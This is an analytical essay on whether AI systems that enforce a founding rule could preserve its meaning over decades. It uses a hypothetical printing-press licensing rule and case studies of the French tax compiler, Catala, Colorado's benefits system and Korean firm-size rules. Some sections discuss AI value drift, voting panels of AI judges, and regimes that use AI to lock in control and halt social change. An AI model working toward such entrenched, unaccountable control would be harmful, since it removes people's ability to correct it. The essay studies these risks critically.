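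The institution will ask the judge only if it recognises that it does not know the answer, and in the original story the enforcer had no doubts about office printers. The institution would also consult the judge on high-stakes decisions, which might include those affecting the hospitals but probably not one that takes a single machine from a tenants' association.

The platform migration in year 58 is harder to catch. It made forty slow printers count as one fast one, although no AI's values had changed and nobody saw the register's layout as a legal question. The paper's safeguards are designed mainly for AI systems whose goals might shift, and this change happened in the ordinary software around them. The founders could require the judge to approve every software change, but the engineers would still have to know which details to mention.

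Formation Research, by contrast, suggests forcing a controlling AI to restart as a way to end a lock-in, since the AI's goals would revert to an earlier configuration that no longer fitted the world, and it would have to establish its control again. Both accounts can be right, depending on which system is restarted. Restarting an adviser causes little disruption if the rest of the institution keeps running, but restarting the system that governs could leave the country, for a while, with an enforcer that has no information about most of what it is supposed to regulate.

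### The arithmetic of voting

Finnveden and colleagues also propose putting the same question to many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority. If each of five judges has a chance *p* of getting a case wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 1 per cent this comes to about one in 100,000. In a million cases a single judge would make 10,000 mistakes, and the panel would make about ten.

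If all five judges make the same errors, the panel is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge. Even a small proportion of shared errors makes the vote much less reliable. If one in ten of each judge's errors is common to all five and the rest are independent, the panel gets about 1,000 cases in a million wrong, a hundred times as many as if all the errors were independent. Adding more judges barely reduces that number.

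Copies of one founding judge share the same weights and training, so they will share most of their blind spots. Given identical briefings, they would give identical answers, apart from any randomness in how they run. The paper claims only that voting removes drift that is "effectively random", which is why its judges receive different briefings. But different briefings cannot correct what the judges learned beforehand. If they all learned from the printing works of the founding year that a press is a machine that puts words on paper in quantity, all five may well vote to take the hospitals' printers.

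Voting also needs a short list of options. For open-ended questions, the paper suggests that a few systems could propose plans and a majority would have to approve one as safe. It compares this to the rule in some armed forces that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

### When the briefing decides the case

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and resisting attack solid, but are less sure about drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, and think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to. But they acknowledge that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

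Error correction protects stored data, but it doesn't prevent a system from changing as it correctly processes new information. Human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AGI's values are like that, learning about the world may sometimes shift them. A freshly started AI judge avoids most of this risk because it has learned nothing since the founding, but it still has to learn whatever the case requires. After sixty years that could be a lot, and somebody has to decide how to summarise it.

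The judge could be given either of two accurate briefings about the unlicensed news site. It would learn from the first that a woman keeps a machine in a rented room, that the machine has never printed anything, and that people elsewhere read text on screens. It would learn from the second that an unlicensed publisher delivers a daily newspaper to fifty thousand readers by a method that has largely replaced paper. The judge might well leave her alone if given the first briefing and shut her down if given the second.

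What, then, counts as drift, and what is a proper response to new facts? The paper answers that this depends on the goal, but it gives three signs that a better-informed version of an AI has drifted:

1. The original expressed its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the new version's wishes contradict them.
2. A short but faithful summary of what the new version wants, or of how it reasons, would convince a less-informed version that the new one has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
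3. The judgment depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

The second sign is the reason to have less-informed versions check more-informed ones. The less-informed versions can question the new one about its reasoning, while other AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed versions object. The third sign is the reason to start several copies and give each the evidence in a different order.

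None of these settles the case of the news site. The founders said nothing about websites, so the first sign is absent. Whether a less-informed judge objects depends on which of the two descriptions it hears. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a summary missing something crucial can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the institution needs either a strict definition of "faithful" or judges who are very slow to object. The third test would show that the answer depends on the briefing, but not which answer is faithful to the original rule.

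There may be no such answer. On Waismann's account, the founders never limited their concept of a press in this direction, so the judge has to make a new decision rather than recover an earlier one. Finnveden and colleagues see some value in that, because a central judge can settle an unclear point once for everyone, which at least gives people a consistent rule. But a ruling of this kind resembles what a supreme court does when it extends an old law, and the founders stored a judge to avoid such courts.

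Current models may be especially sensitive to their briefings. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) claims that today's language models rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt instead of carrying them over from earlier exchanges. Its argument is conceptual, and it may not apply to the far more capable systems that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. But if the claim is right, a judge built with current methods would take much of its view of a case from whoever wrote the briefing.

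### Halting change

An institution can also avoid cases that its judges cannot handle. If an argument or piece of information always makes them disagree, the institution can build simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it from the judges. When it must decide, it can choose an option that is not ideal but certainly not disastrous. It could also stop philosophical inquiry, on the grounds that values that would not survive examination can last indefinitely if nobody examines them. At the extreme, it could halt technological progress and all other social change, so that it never faced a dilemma its founders had not considered.

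Stagnation is a good way to keep a rule applicable, because if society doesn't change, neither does *C*(*t*), the set of cases that reach the enforcer in year *t*. The authors are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years because it could stagnate completely. But stagnation also makes most of the AI machinery unnecessary, since a country without new inventions has little need for a judge that can reason about them.

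Holding a licensing rule fixed in this way would require much more control than its founders are likely to accept. The example of the pamphleteer with five slow printers shows that banning new inventions would not be enough. The institution would also have to control what people buy, where they keep it and how they do business. A rule about printing presses would need a much larger body of rules to protect it, and those rules would raise unclear cases of their own.

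Outsiders would have to stand still as well. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. They expect their institution to dominate the world, which would remove this problem. Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to eliminate, though he thinks it might end if one power gained a large enough lead. (Hanson adds, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years, which need not worry anyone planning for sixty.)

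### Whether values can be kept apart from knowledge

Most of these safeguards would be pointless if designers could store an AI's goals in a separate component that learning never changes, such as a formula that scores outcomes. A reader asked the authors why the founders would need an elaborate institution if this were possible, since they would only have to protect one file. One of the authors agreed that the discussion of drift would then be mostly irrelevant, and said the paper was written mainly for the harder case, in which values are mixed up with everything else.

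*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives some reason to expect the harder case. It argues that evolution spread the values of organisms over a huge variety of mechanisms throughout the body rather than putting them in a separate "value" module. It adds that language models get their values mostly from the human texts they are trained on, which express a great diversity of goals and perspectives. This suggests that engineers will not get a clean separation by training models as they do now, though it does not show that they could never build one, since they need not copy evolution.

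Separation would help an enforcer less than the exchange implies. Suppose that the goal component contains only the sentence "nobody may operate a printing press without a licence", and that learning cannot alter it. The system still has to decide what a printing press is using its general knowledge of the world, which has to grow. The retrained enforcer could have kept the same goal and still begun to treat websites as presses. Designers could try to protect the concept too by storing a fixed definition, but the three legal definitions of a printing press show how quickly a fixed definition can begin to cover the wrong machines.

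### Error correction above the level of bits

Some critics think error correction can't do as much as the argument requires. They point out that AI systems have many layers, from transistors to neural network circuits and the decisions that depend on them, and that a method for correcting errors in one layer is little help in finding them in the next. What counts as an error also becomes less clear at higher layers. A defender of the optimistic view replied to one critic that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting code to stay practically uncorrupted for as long as the universe could support it. The critic answered that this treats such codes as if they could magically work across all the layers at once.

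The critics go on to argue, without demonstrating it, that no method could ever keep an AGI under control. Their narrower point is sound. A code can repair a damaged bit because the other copies show what the bit used to be, but an enforcer deciding a case about an office printer may have no earlier decision to compare it with. Finnveden and colleagues would largely agree, since they use codes only for storage and computation and rely on judges, tests and supervisors for the rest. Those methods can find many mistakes, but they offer nothing like the near-certainty of the calculation about bits.

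### Who maintains the judge

In *AGI and Lock-in*, AI systems take over every task that the institution needs to survive, which presumably includes maintaining its computers. This removes the human maintainers, who retire, forget and quarrel, but the AI systems still have to do the maintenance. Formation Research finds the stability of present-day computing encouraging, and cites operating systems that behave consistently when people replace the hardware. These operating systems stay consistent because programmers keep adapting them, and the US government's old systems show what happens when that work falls behind.

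The judge itself should be one of the easier things to maintain. Given its weights and a briefing, its answer follows from a long but fully specified calculation, so that calculation is close to an S-type program in Lehman's sense. After a migration, the maintainers can run old briefings through the new machine and compare the results with the originals.

The systems that prepare the briefings are much harder to hold fixed, because they are E-type programs and need retraining as the world changes. They must notice when a case is unclear, collect the facts, and explain them in terms that a judge from the founding year can understand. That explanation may take a paragraph in year 10, but by year 60 it could take a history of computing. As the news site example shows, a change in how these systems describe a case can alter the ruling even if the judge itself is unchanged. The judge can ask for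 more information, and the institution can have several systems write competing briefings. But if all of them learned from the same recent texts, they will share errors, so adding more systems will help less, as with adding voters who share errors.

Later work has mostly built on the original argument without examining this part of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), call *AGI and Lock-in* the best extended discussion of the subject and suggest that AI could help the constitution of a world government last for an extremely long time. Formation Research says nobody has explicitly worked on the error-correction properties since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced them.

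The Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that a regime does not need perfect technology at the start. If it can secure itself for ten years, it can use that time to develop the means to last another twenty, and then another forty, a process the essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". The essay considers it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects.

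This makes the task easier for a regime that only wants to stay in power. Founders who want to preserve a rule's meaning would have to get through the early decades, when the technology is weakest and patches are probably most frequent. If they store a good judge on the first day, later maintainers can at least ask it whether those patches were right. If the judge becomes available only in year 30, it will learn the rule from people who have lived with the speed limit for ten years, and it may preserve the limit as faithfully as the rule.

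## The view that change can be managed so that rules keep their meaning

Many engineers would accept Lehman's first law and still think that founders can preserve the meaning of their rule. To do this, maintainers need a precise specification of what the program must do in every case, and a conformance test, a set of cases with required answers that each new version must reproduce before it replaces the old one.

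The French income tax is a good test of this view. The tax law changes every year, but the tax authority has also replaced the program that turns its tax rules into a working calculator, a project that was supposed to leave the rules exactly as they were. Any change in a household's tax caused by that replacement would have been a decision flip.

### Thirty years of the French tax calculator

The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. Taxpayers check an online form, most of it already filled in, and the tax authority's software works out what they owe. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes how this software had aged. The authority wrote its rules in M, a language it designed for the purpose in 1990. A compiler, a program that translates one programming language into another, turned about 90,000 lines of M into 535,000 lines of the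 widely used language C.

M is a very simple language in which programmers cannot define their own functions. In the 1990s the authority wanted to run the whole calculation twice with slightly different inputs, so that taxpayers could see the effect of a reform. M could not express this, and nobody at the authority knew how to extend the language, so in 1995 the staff began writing the extra logic directly in C. The C code grew to 35,000 lines as they added special cases, and the authority kept it secret for fear that someone might exploit security flaws in it. As a result, nobody outside the authority could fully reproduce a tax bill, even after most of the M rules were published.

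The researchers set out to write a new compiler, called Mlang, and a small companion language to replace the C code. First they had to find out what M programs did, which took more than a year. They began by entering invented households into the authority's public tax simulator and adjusting their own account of M until its answers matched the simulator's. This persuaded the authority to take them seriously and let them read the old compiler's source code in its offices, as long as they took nothing away. They wrote down the meaning of M as mathematical definitions and used a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, to show that every well-formed M program produces either a value or an error, so the definitions leave no case out.

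### Blank boxes and rounding

Some of their findings would be hard to guess from the tax law. When a taxpayer leaves a box blank, M treats the entry as undefined rather than zero. If a rule adds an undefined entry to a number, M counts the entry as zero. But if a rule multiplies by it or compares it with a number, the result is undefined too, and so is anything that depends on the comparison.

Suppose a rule gives households with more than two children a tax break of 500 euros and all other households 200 euros. A couple owes 1,000 euros and leaves the box for children blank. In M, checking whether an undefined number is greater than two gives an undefined result, so the tax break is also undefined, and subtracting it from 1,000 leaves 1,000. A programmer who rewrote this rule in a modern language might well set every blank box to zero. Zero is not greater than two, so the couple would get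 the 200-euro break and pay 800 euros.

The authority's programmers knew about this behaviour. Where they wanted M to treat a blank as zero, they wrote "+ 0" after the name of the box. This looks redundant to anyone else, and a maintainer who removed it could take a tax break away from every household that had left the box blank.

The behaviour comes partly from how the old compiler worked. For each rule it produced two calculations in C, one for the amount and one for whether the amount was defined, with 0 standing for "undefined". Anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so anything multiplied by an undefined entry became undefined, and this technical choice in the compiler became part of how France calculates its income tax.

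Rounding is just as easy to get wrong. The usual way to round a positive amount is to add 0.5 and cut off the fraction. M adds 0.50005, presumably so that tiny errors in computer arithmetic do not cause an exact half to be rounded down. An amount of 100.49996 becomes 101.00001 and then 101, whereas ordinary rounding gives 100.

The two methods disagree only when the fraction lies between 0.49995 and 0.5. If fractions were evenly spread, the methods would disagree about 50 times in a million, and a test of 476 households with one rounding each would have about a 2 per cent chance of catching the difference. Real tax calculations round more than once, so the true chance is higher. Merigoux and colleagues missed the rule when comparing answers, and found it only when they studied the C code that the old compiler produced.

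### From the first tests to real tax bills

Lawyers at the authority write test cases by hand every year. The researchers extracted 476 usable ones, and Mlang reproduced the required result in all of them. They then used the tests to check the effect of changing how the computer does arithmetic. Every test still passed with 1,024-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, but some answers were wrong when they changed the direction in which the computer rounds the last digit of each intermediate result. Tests like these give a maintainer some evidence about which parts of a system are safe to change.

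The lawyers' cases covered a fairly narrow range of households. Randomly altering these cases produced 1,267 more, but they stayed close to the originals. The researchers then tried fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and keeps those that make the software do something new. Fuzzing produced about 30,000 valid households, which the researchers reduced to 275. These tested calculations that the lawyers' cases had missed, and revealed a few bugs in Mlang itself.

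In 2020 the researchers had seen only part of the authority's private tests. By September 2022, Mlang passed all of them for incomes from 2018 to 2021, according to the project's public description, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*. OCamlPro, a software company that had started preparing Mlang for production in 2021, also compared it with the old calculator on real-life inputs.

OCamlPro had planned to finish by the end of 2023. Its review *2024 at OCamlPro* reports that the authority first used Mlang in production in 2024, and that Mlang computed "the exact same results" at a similar speed. This claim presumably covers only the cases that the old compiler could handle. When a number was too large for the space reserved for it, the old compiler overflowed, and staff had to inspect and recalculate the case by hand. The company was still working on a replacement for the multi-year calculations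 in C.

The researchers' public copy of Mlang became read-only on 30 January 2026. By the spring, data.code.gouv.fr, a French government index of public software, listed a new, recently updated copy among the tax authority's projects. The authority has probably taken over the compiler and still relies on it, though these records do not prove that it used Mlang to calculate the tax bills of 2025 or 2026.

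This is strong evidence for the engineers' view. The system had more than half a million lines of code and had run for over thirty years, and much of the knowledge of how it worked had been lost. The authority still replaced the system's compiler without any reported change in what people owed. The replacement took specialists years, and it depended on the old system still running so that they could query it to find out how it behaved.

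### Code beside the law

MLanguage warns that a perfect score on these tests shows only that Mlang reproduces the authority's own calculation, and that the authority's rules might not be faithful to the law. Checking whether they are faithful is hard in M, because one article of the law can correspond to several rules scattered through the code.

In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) propose a programming language that would make the check easier. A programmer and a lawyer put the code that implements each paragraph of a law next to that paragraph. The main obstacle is that a law usually gives the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later, while a programmer usually handles the exceptions first.

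Section 121 of the US tax code, which the paper uses as its example, lets people leave the profit from selling a home out of their taxable income if they owned and lived in it for two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the amount at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and withdraw the benefit from anyone who has used it for another sale within two years. Catala has a built-in way for one piece of code to override another under certain conditions, so each paragraph can have its own code, arranged in the order of the law. If Congress raised the cap for single people, a maintainer would change one number in the code beside the paragraph that sets it.

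This arrangement would be useful to a founder whose text never changes, because a reviewer could question any new code that appeared beside an old paragraph. The limit of 1,000 impressions an hour from year 20 would have had no paragraph beside it, so a builder who found it in year 58 would have known at once that someone had added it, but not whether to keep it.

Researchers found a bug in the official program for French family benefits when they encoded the rules in Catala. But code written alongside a law still contains decisions that the law leaves open. The 2021 version of Catala counted periods in days and left its users to decide how many days "two years" meant. There are 730 days from 1 March 2021 to 1 March 2023, but 731 between the same dates two years later, because of the leap year. If the programmer writes 731, someone who owned a house for the whole first period fails a two-year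 ownership test. If the programmer writes 730, someone who sold a day early in the second period passes. A conformance test based on either program would preserve the programmer's choice.

Catala is also meant only for what its designers call computational law, such as taxes, benefits and pensions, where officials are not generally expected to use judgment. The designers think a general system for classifying real situations is out of reach for now. Inria's *package catala*, the language's listing in a software catalogue, describes Catala as a research project whose compiler is still unstable.

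### Language models that update tax software

AI systems may maintain AI enforcers, and tax software gives some idea of how. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) is about US programs that developers have to update by hand when tax law changes. It argues that official descriptions of these changes are precise enough for a language model to translate into code. The models in the study wrote ten candidate programs, and one of the main difficulties was ranking them by how well they implemented the law.

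Language models have become much better at programming since then, so more of the ten would probably be right today. But someone still has to know what the right answer is. If all ten pass every test but two give different results for a household nobody thought to include, the tests provide no reason to prefer either. The two patches for office printers had this problem, since both spared the hospitals and nobody had asked about the newsletter. Having the model write the tests too would not help much, because it could misread the law the same way both times.

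### What a conformance test can miss

The most obvious weakness of conformance tests, which the newsletter points to, is that they cover only the cases someone has thought of. The tests that Merigoux and colleagues received in 2020 included none for the special rules that apply when the authority corrects a tax bill after an audit. A mistake in those rules could have gone unnoticed however well Mlang did on the tests.

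Engineers have partial answers to this. Fuzzing finds cases that people overlook, and running the old and new systems side by side on real inputs finds cases that occur in practice. The side-by-side comparison would probably have caught the error in the year 58 platform migration, when forty slow printers began to count as one fast press, if the leaflet company was already in the register. With a formal specification, engineers can sometimes prove that a property holds in every case. The prototype in *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* uses an automated solver to infer general properties of the French tax calculation. A founder might want a proof, for example, that buying a slower machine never makes someone need a licence, but again someone has to think of the property.

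Conformance tests preserve old mistakes along with old rules. If maintainers take the required answers from the system's past decisions, later versions must repeat any wrong decisions. French taxpayers can at least challenge a miscalculation in court, because the law exists separately from the program. A country that has handed its founding rules to an AI enforcer may have no court where people can challenge the enforcer's mistakes.

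The hardest problem for a founder is that people revise the tests too. Many of the French lawyers' test cases belonged to earlier editions of the tax law and described households that the current program would reject. Revising them does no harm in France, because each change follows a new law. The maintainers of a founding rule have no new law to justify their changes. Suppose that the enforcer's tests, written before anyone had seen an office printer, include a case in which a small machine that puts words on paper needs a licence. The patch that spares the hospitals fails that test, so the maintainers have to drop the patch or change the test. If they change the test, every later version will have to match their answer instead of the founders'.

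Founders could make this harder by locking the original tests and requiring a public record of every exception, which would show later generations where practice had departed from the founders' answers. To keep the tests usable, someone would still have to translate old cases into new formats and newer language, in which "printer" usually means a machine rather than a person.

### Enforcers without a formal specification

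The French methods apply almost directly to the ordinary software in an AI enforcer. Engineers can specify how the register counts machines, how the speed limit works and when a licence expires, and they can check each new version against the old one.

The model that decides whether something is a printing press has no specification of this kind, but Merigoux and colleagues also lacked one for M at first. They used the running system as their standard and ran a series of invented households through it. Founders could allow for the same method by keeping the original AI system unchanged as a reference version. It would be available at any hour and could process millions of test cases, far more than the researchers could enter by hand.

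Once the researchers knew what M's operations did, they could calculate the result for any household, including ones nobody had tested. They also found the rounding rule by reading code. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in this way and list the rules it follows. A retrained model that matches the reference version on every test might therefore differ from it on the next case, and only statistical methods can set an upper bound on how often this happens.

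If a new version decides a share *q* of cases differently, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases reveal no difference is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 3/*n*. After 476 random cases with no changed decisions, maintainers could be fairly confident that the new version changes fewer than 0.63 per cent of decisions, which still allows about 6,300 changes in a million. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about three million cases with no changes. An AI system could process that many, but the maintainers would have to keep them out of the training data, because a model can learn the answers to particular cases without learning the rule behind them.

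The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. It works well for rotary presses, whose cases hardly change. It is least useful for new inventions, which are the usual reason for retraining. The reference version will answer questions about a website, but its answers may be erratic, and matching them would defeat the purpose of the retraining. Maintainers could require agreement on old kinds of machine and allow disagreement on new ones, but they would then have to decide whether a machine such as an office printer counts as old or new.

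Comparing the two models on the unlicensed news site would at least show the maintainers, before the new version took over, that the retrained model classifies the site as a press and the old one did not. They could then treat the change as an error and correct the model, or accept it and add the site to the tests as a case that needs a licence.

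## Whether fixing a bug changes the rule

Maintainers can call the retrained model's answer about the news site an error only if they already know the right answer. This holds for any bug, because a bug is a departure from what somebody specified. The enforcer has a bug wherever its decision differs from the one the founding rule requires. Anyone can find the enforcer's decision by running the software, but to find the required decision, somebody has to read the rule and interpret it. A maintainer who changes how the software decides a case has therefore decided what the rule means in that case.

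It is often obvious whether fixing a bug changes the rule, but not always. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes an algorithm that Arkansas adopted in 2016 to decide how much home care disabled people needed. It reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". That may well have been literally true. Whether the program had a bug depends on whether one judges it by the wording of its criteria or by their purpose.

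### Three kinds of fix

Suppose the register of printing licences cuts off names after thirty characters. The enforcer cannot find the licence of a firm with a longer name, so it seizes the firm's press. The founding rule forbids operating a press without a licence, and this firm has one, so the code contradicts a clear text. A patch that lengthens the name field restores the rule. It makes more sense to count the fault as the reinterpretation and the patch as its reversal, because the fault moved the applied rule away from the text and the patch moves it back. On a strict definition, though, even this patch is a reinterpretation, since it changes decisions while the written rule stays the same.

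By contrast, whoever wrote the patch that spared the hospitals in year 20 was making law, as anyone who fixes the software does when the text leaves a case open. Everyone agreed that the seizures were a fault, but the text does not settle whether an office printer is a press, and nobody could derive a limit of 1,000 impressions an hour from it. In Hart's terms, the firm with the long name falls in the rule's core and the office printer in its penumbra.

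A third situation arises when the error is old. Suppose the software has always treated a blank licence date as a valid licence. Presses built before the founding year never received a date, so the enforcer has left their owners alone. A maintainer notices this in year 30. By then people have bought and sold these presses, borrowed money against them and built businesses on them. The fix agrees with the text, which is clear, but it changes the rule that these people have lived under for thirty years. Founders who wanted the text obeyed would want the fix, but those who wanted the same decisions in year 60 as on the first day would have to keep the error.

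A single patch can both restore a rule and settle a question that its text leaves open. To find the firm with the long name, a maintainer might match licences by address instead of by name. This restores the rule for that firm, but it also decides whether two publishers at the same address can share a licence. One therefore has to classify each decision that a patch changes, rather than only classifying the patch by what its author meant to repair.

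### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Software can contain many rules that plainly contradict the text of the law. In September 2004 Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which helps decide who receives food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute. Some errors favored applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

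The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, against a national rate of 5.5. Officials were sometimes slow to act on faults they knew about. A newspaper reported on the cancer patients in May 2005, but the programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007.

Citron asked the state for the system's rule tables and the programmers' notes but received only the release notes that listed corrections. Her figure is therefore probably close to the number of fixes, nearly one a day for two and a half years. It would not include errors that nobody had noticed by 2007.

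In most of Citron's examples, the law was clear and the code contradicted it, so correcting the code restored the rule. One example is harder to classify. When a worker recorded that an applicant was homeless, CBMS displayed a question about whether the person was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy called for. Citron imagines a woman of sixty who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Under federal law, people count as homeless even during a temporary stay with someone else of up to 90 days. If CBMS does not classify the woman as homeless, the worker may have misunderstood the facts, a programmer may have left out the 90-day provision, or the answer about begging may have counted against her. Because the system kept no record of how it reached a decision, neither she nor a maintainer trying to work out what kind of fix was needed could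 tell which had happened.

### Why programmers change policy

Colorado's programmers mostly did not mean to make policy. Calo and Citron say that erroneous rules got into such systems more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose. Citron gives several explanations. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones and lose nuances. Programmers seldom know the policy area, and governments often hire the same contractors for many different programmes. Programmers also like yes-or-no questions, while the law often has layers of exceptions. Federal law at the time limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can be responsible too. Where policy is unclear,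 front-line staff develop their own working rules, which a programmer may then automate.

This can happen without a programmer disagreeing with the law. It can also happen when people write fixes, because they are translating the same law into code.

Citron's remedies are mainly about letting other people see and test the encoded rules:

- Vendors should publish the source code, and systems should record the facts and rules behind each decision.
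- Independent policy experts should write test cases, expected and unexpected, for agencies to run before launch and whenever policy changes.
- Review boards should let the public comment on how agencies design and test these systems.
- Agencies should consider not automating policies that have never gone through public rulemaking.

She also separates programming slips from new rules. Agencies could correct the cancer rule at once, because the programmers may have understood the policy and made a mistake in encoding it. The question about beggars arguably created a new rule, so the agency should have published it and invited comments. She concedes that encoding always involves some interpretation and that no agency could consult the public on every instance. To show where the boundary lies, she cites a 1996 case in which a federal appeals court struck down an agency's requirement of an eight-foot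 fence. The agency had presented the number as an interpretation of an existing rule, but the court considered it an arbitrary choice that did not follow from the rule. By that standard, the limit of 1,000 impressions an hour would also be a new rule.

A founder could adopt most of this, but the last step is difficult because Citron's distinction depends on somebody having the authority to make a new rule when the maintainers discover that they need one. If nobody may amend the founding rules, nobody has that authority. The maintainers can recognise that a patch would make law, but then they must either apply the patch without authority or leave the hospitals without printers.

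CBMS was still causing trouble long after the corrections that Citron counted. According to a case study by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in food assistance, and in 2017 auditors questioned more than $43 million in Medicaid payments because of defects in the system. Independent assessments in 2025 found "spaghetti code", in which so many parts depended on one another that even small changes were risky and expensive. To improve the system, engineers would have had to untangle years of quick fixes and workarounds. The state concluded that rebuilding it would be safer than repairing it, at an estimated cost of $140–190 million over three to four years. (The study relies on interviews with senior state officials, who presumably had an interest in defending that choice.)

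The builders of the new system can at least look up each benefit rule in a statute and ignore what the old code did, but builders replacing the press enforcer could not do this, because its founding text is a single sentence.

### Choices that encoding forces

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) summarises several studies that suggest lawyers would also run into Colorado's problems. In 2021 Witt and colleagues had legally trained people turn parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms. The coders knew how to read a statute, so ignorance of the law cannot be the main explanation. The result suggests that founders could leave a glossary for maintainers to follow as a precaution, though it would cover only the terms that the founders expected to cause disputes.

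Merigoux and colleagues (2023) found many small interpretive choices, which they call micro-choices, in the encoding of French housing benefits. They used legal analysis and interviews and did not compare the outputs of programs. The comparison methods behind the French tax compiler would miss such a choice if the old program and its replacement both contained it, because their outputs would agree.

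Coppola's *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the data from the 2022 general election. According to Bae's summary, the readings produce different sets of deputies, and one reading reproduces the official result. If an official program used that reading and a maintainer rewrote it in good faith to follow another, some seats would go to different people even though the votes and the text of the law were the same.

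These studies are about writing a program for the first time, and a fix is usually much smaller. But a maintainer who rewrites one clause faces the same kind of choice, with the added pressure of a complaint to resolve. Automated tools can help find these choices. Bae mentions a study by Vernie and Grabmair that used a solver, a program that searches for inputs meeting set conditions, to look for cases where language models' encodings of EU provisions gave different results. If the press enforcer's maintainers had run such a search on their two candidate patches for office printers, they could have found the case of the tenants' newsletter before either patch took effect, though they would still have had to decide it.

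### Korean firms and a clause with two readings

Bae's own study compares an encoded rule with what people did under the law. In South Korea, a firm counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise if, among other conditions, its average revenue over three years stays below a ceiling for its industry. The status brings tax, procurement and financing benefits, and listed firms state in their annual reports whether they have it. Bae, a researcher in industrial engineering without legal training, wrote the rule as a program and checked its results against 10,901 of these statements, each for one firm in one year. They cover 1,677 firms between 2015 and 2023.

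The revenue test replaced older tests in 2015. A transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018. It stands in the addenda to the decree that made the change, and the main text of the law does not mention it. For the years 2015 to 2017, a program without this provision agreed with 83–86 per cent of the firms' statements. With it, agreement rose to 89–90 per cent. (Over all nine years the gain was only about one percentage point, because the provision applied in the first few.)

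That improvement resembles correcting the cancer rule in Colorado. The provision gives a date that the first program left out, and adding it made the program follow the law. The next paragraph of the same provision is less clear. In the years that Bae studied, Korean law normally gave a firm that outgrew the limits a three-year grace period, but this paragraph excludes firms with transitional protection from it. That could mean that they have no grace period while the protection lasts but receive one afterwards, or that they never receive one. Bae had encoded the second, stricter reading. The two readings give different answers in 189 firm-years, and the firms' statements matched the stricter one in 130 and the more generous one in 59.

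This is reasonable evidence of how firms understood the clause. A firm that declares itself too large gives up benefits, so it has probably thought about it. Nearly all the firms that took the generous reading, by contrast, had repeated a sentence word for word from earlier reports. But the statements are the firms' own assessments, and the split was close until Bae corrected errors in how the software had read the reports. A practising lawyer also preferred the stricter reading, but advised presenting both readings. Bae found no ruling on the question by a court or ministry.

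A maintainer who switched the program from one reading to the other would change the legal status of 78 firms in at least one year. Overall agreement with the statements would fall only from 89.1 to 88.5 per cent. People running a general accuracy test could easily miss a drop that small or attribute it to noise, even though the switch reverses the meaning of a clause.

Correct answers can also come from the wrong rule. Bae had language models write versions of the program, giving some only the current law, without the transitional provision. One program treated the older firms as if they had entered the ordinary grace period in 2015. It gave the same answers as the transitional provision up to 2017 but could give different ones from 2018. Maintainers who tested such a fix on three years of cases would have accepted it.

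In exploratory comparisons, Bae also found that giving a model the relevant provisions, instead of a fixed list of articles, improved its programs by 2.1 percentage points when measured against Bae's own reading of the law and by 0.6 points when measured against the firms' statements. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a program that matches Bae's reading more closely also reproduces its mistakes. The same would happen to maintainers who checked a fix they wrote against their own understanding of the founding rule.

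### When people rely on the error

Bae changed one part of the program to fit practice. The law was unclear about which year the grace period starts, so Bae chose the year that better matched the firms' statements, which raised overall agreement from 87.3 to 89.1 per cent. The choice held up when Bae tested it on firms that had not been used to make it. Fitting the program to practice works well when practice fills a gap in the text, but it is harder to justify when practice contradicts the text, as it does with the unlicensed old presses.

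People can quickly come to rely on an error. In Colorado, workers learned to enter fictitious data so that the faulty system would give the right answer. Citron cites a count of 5,943 pages of official workarounds. If a programmer then corrects the rule, the fictitious data may produce a wrong answer, so a fix that makes the software follow the law can still harm people whose cases had been decided correctly.

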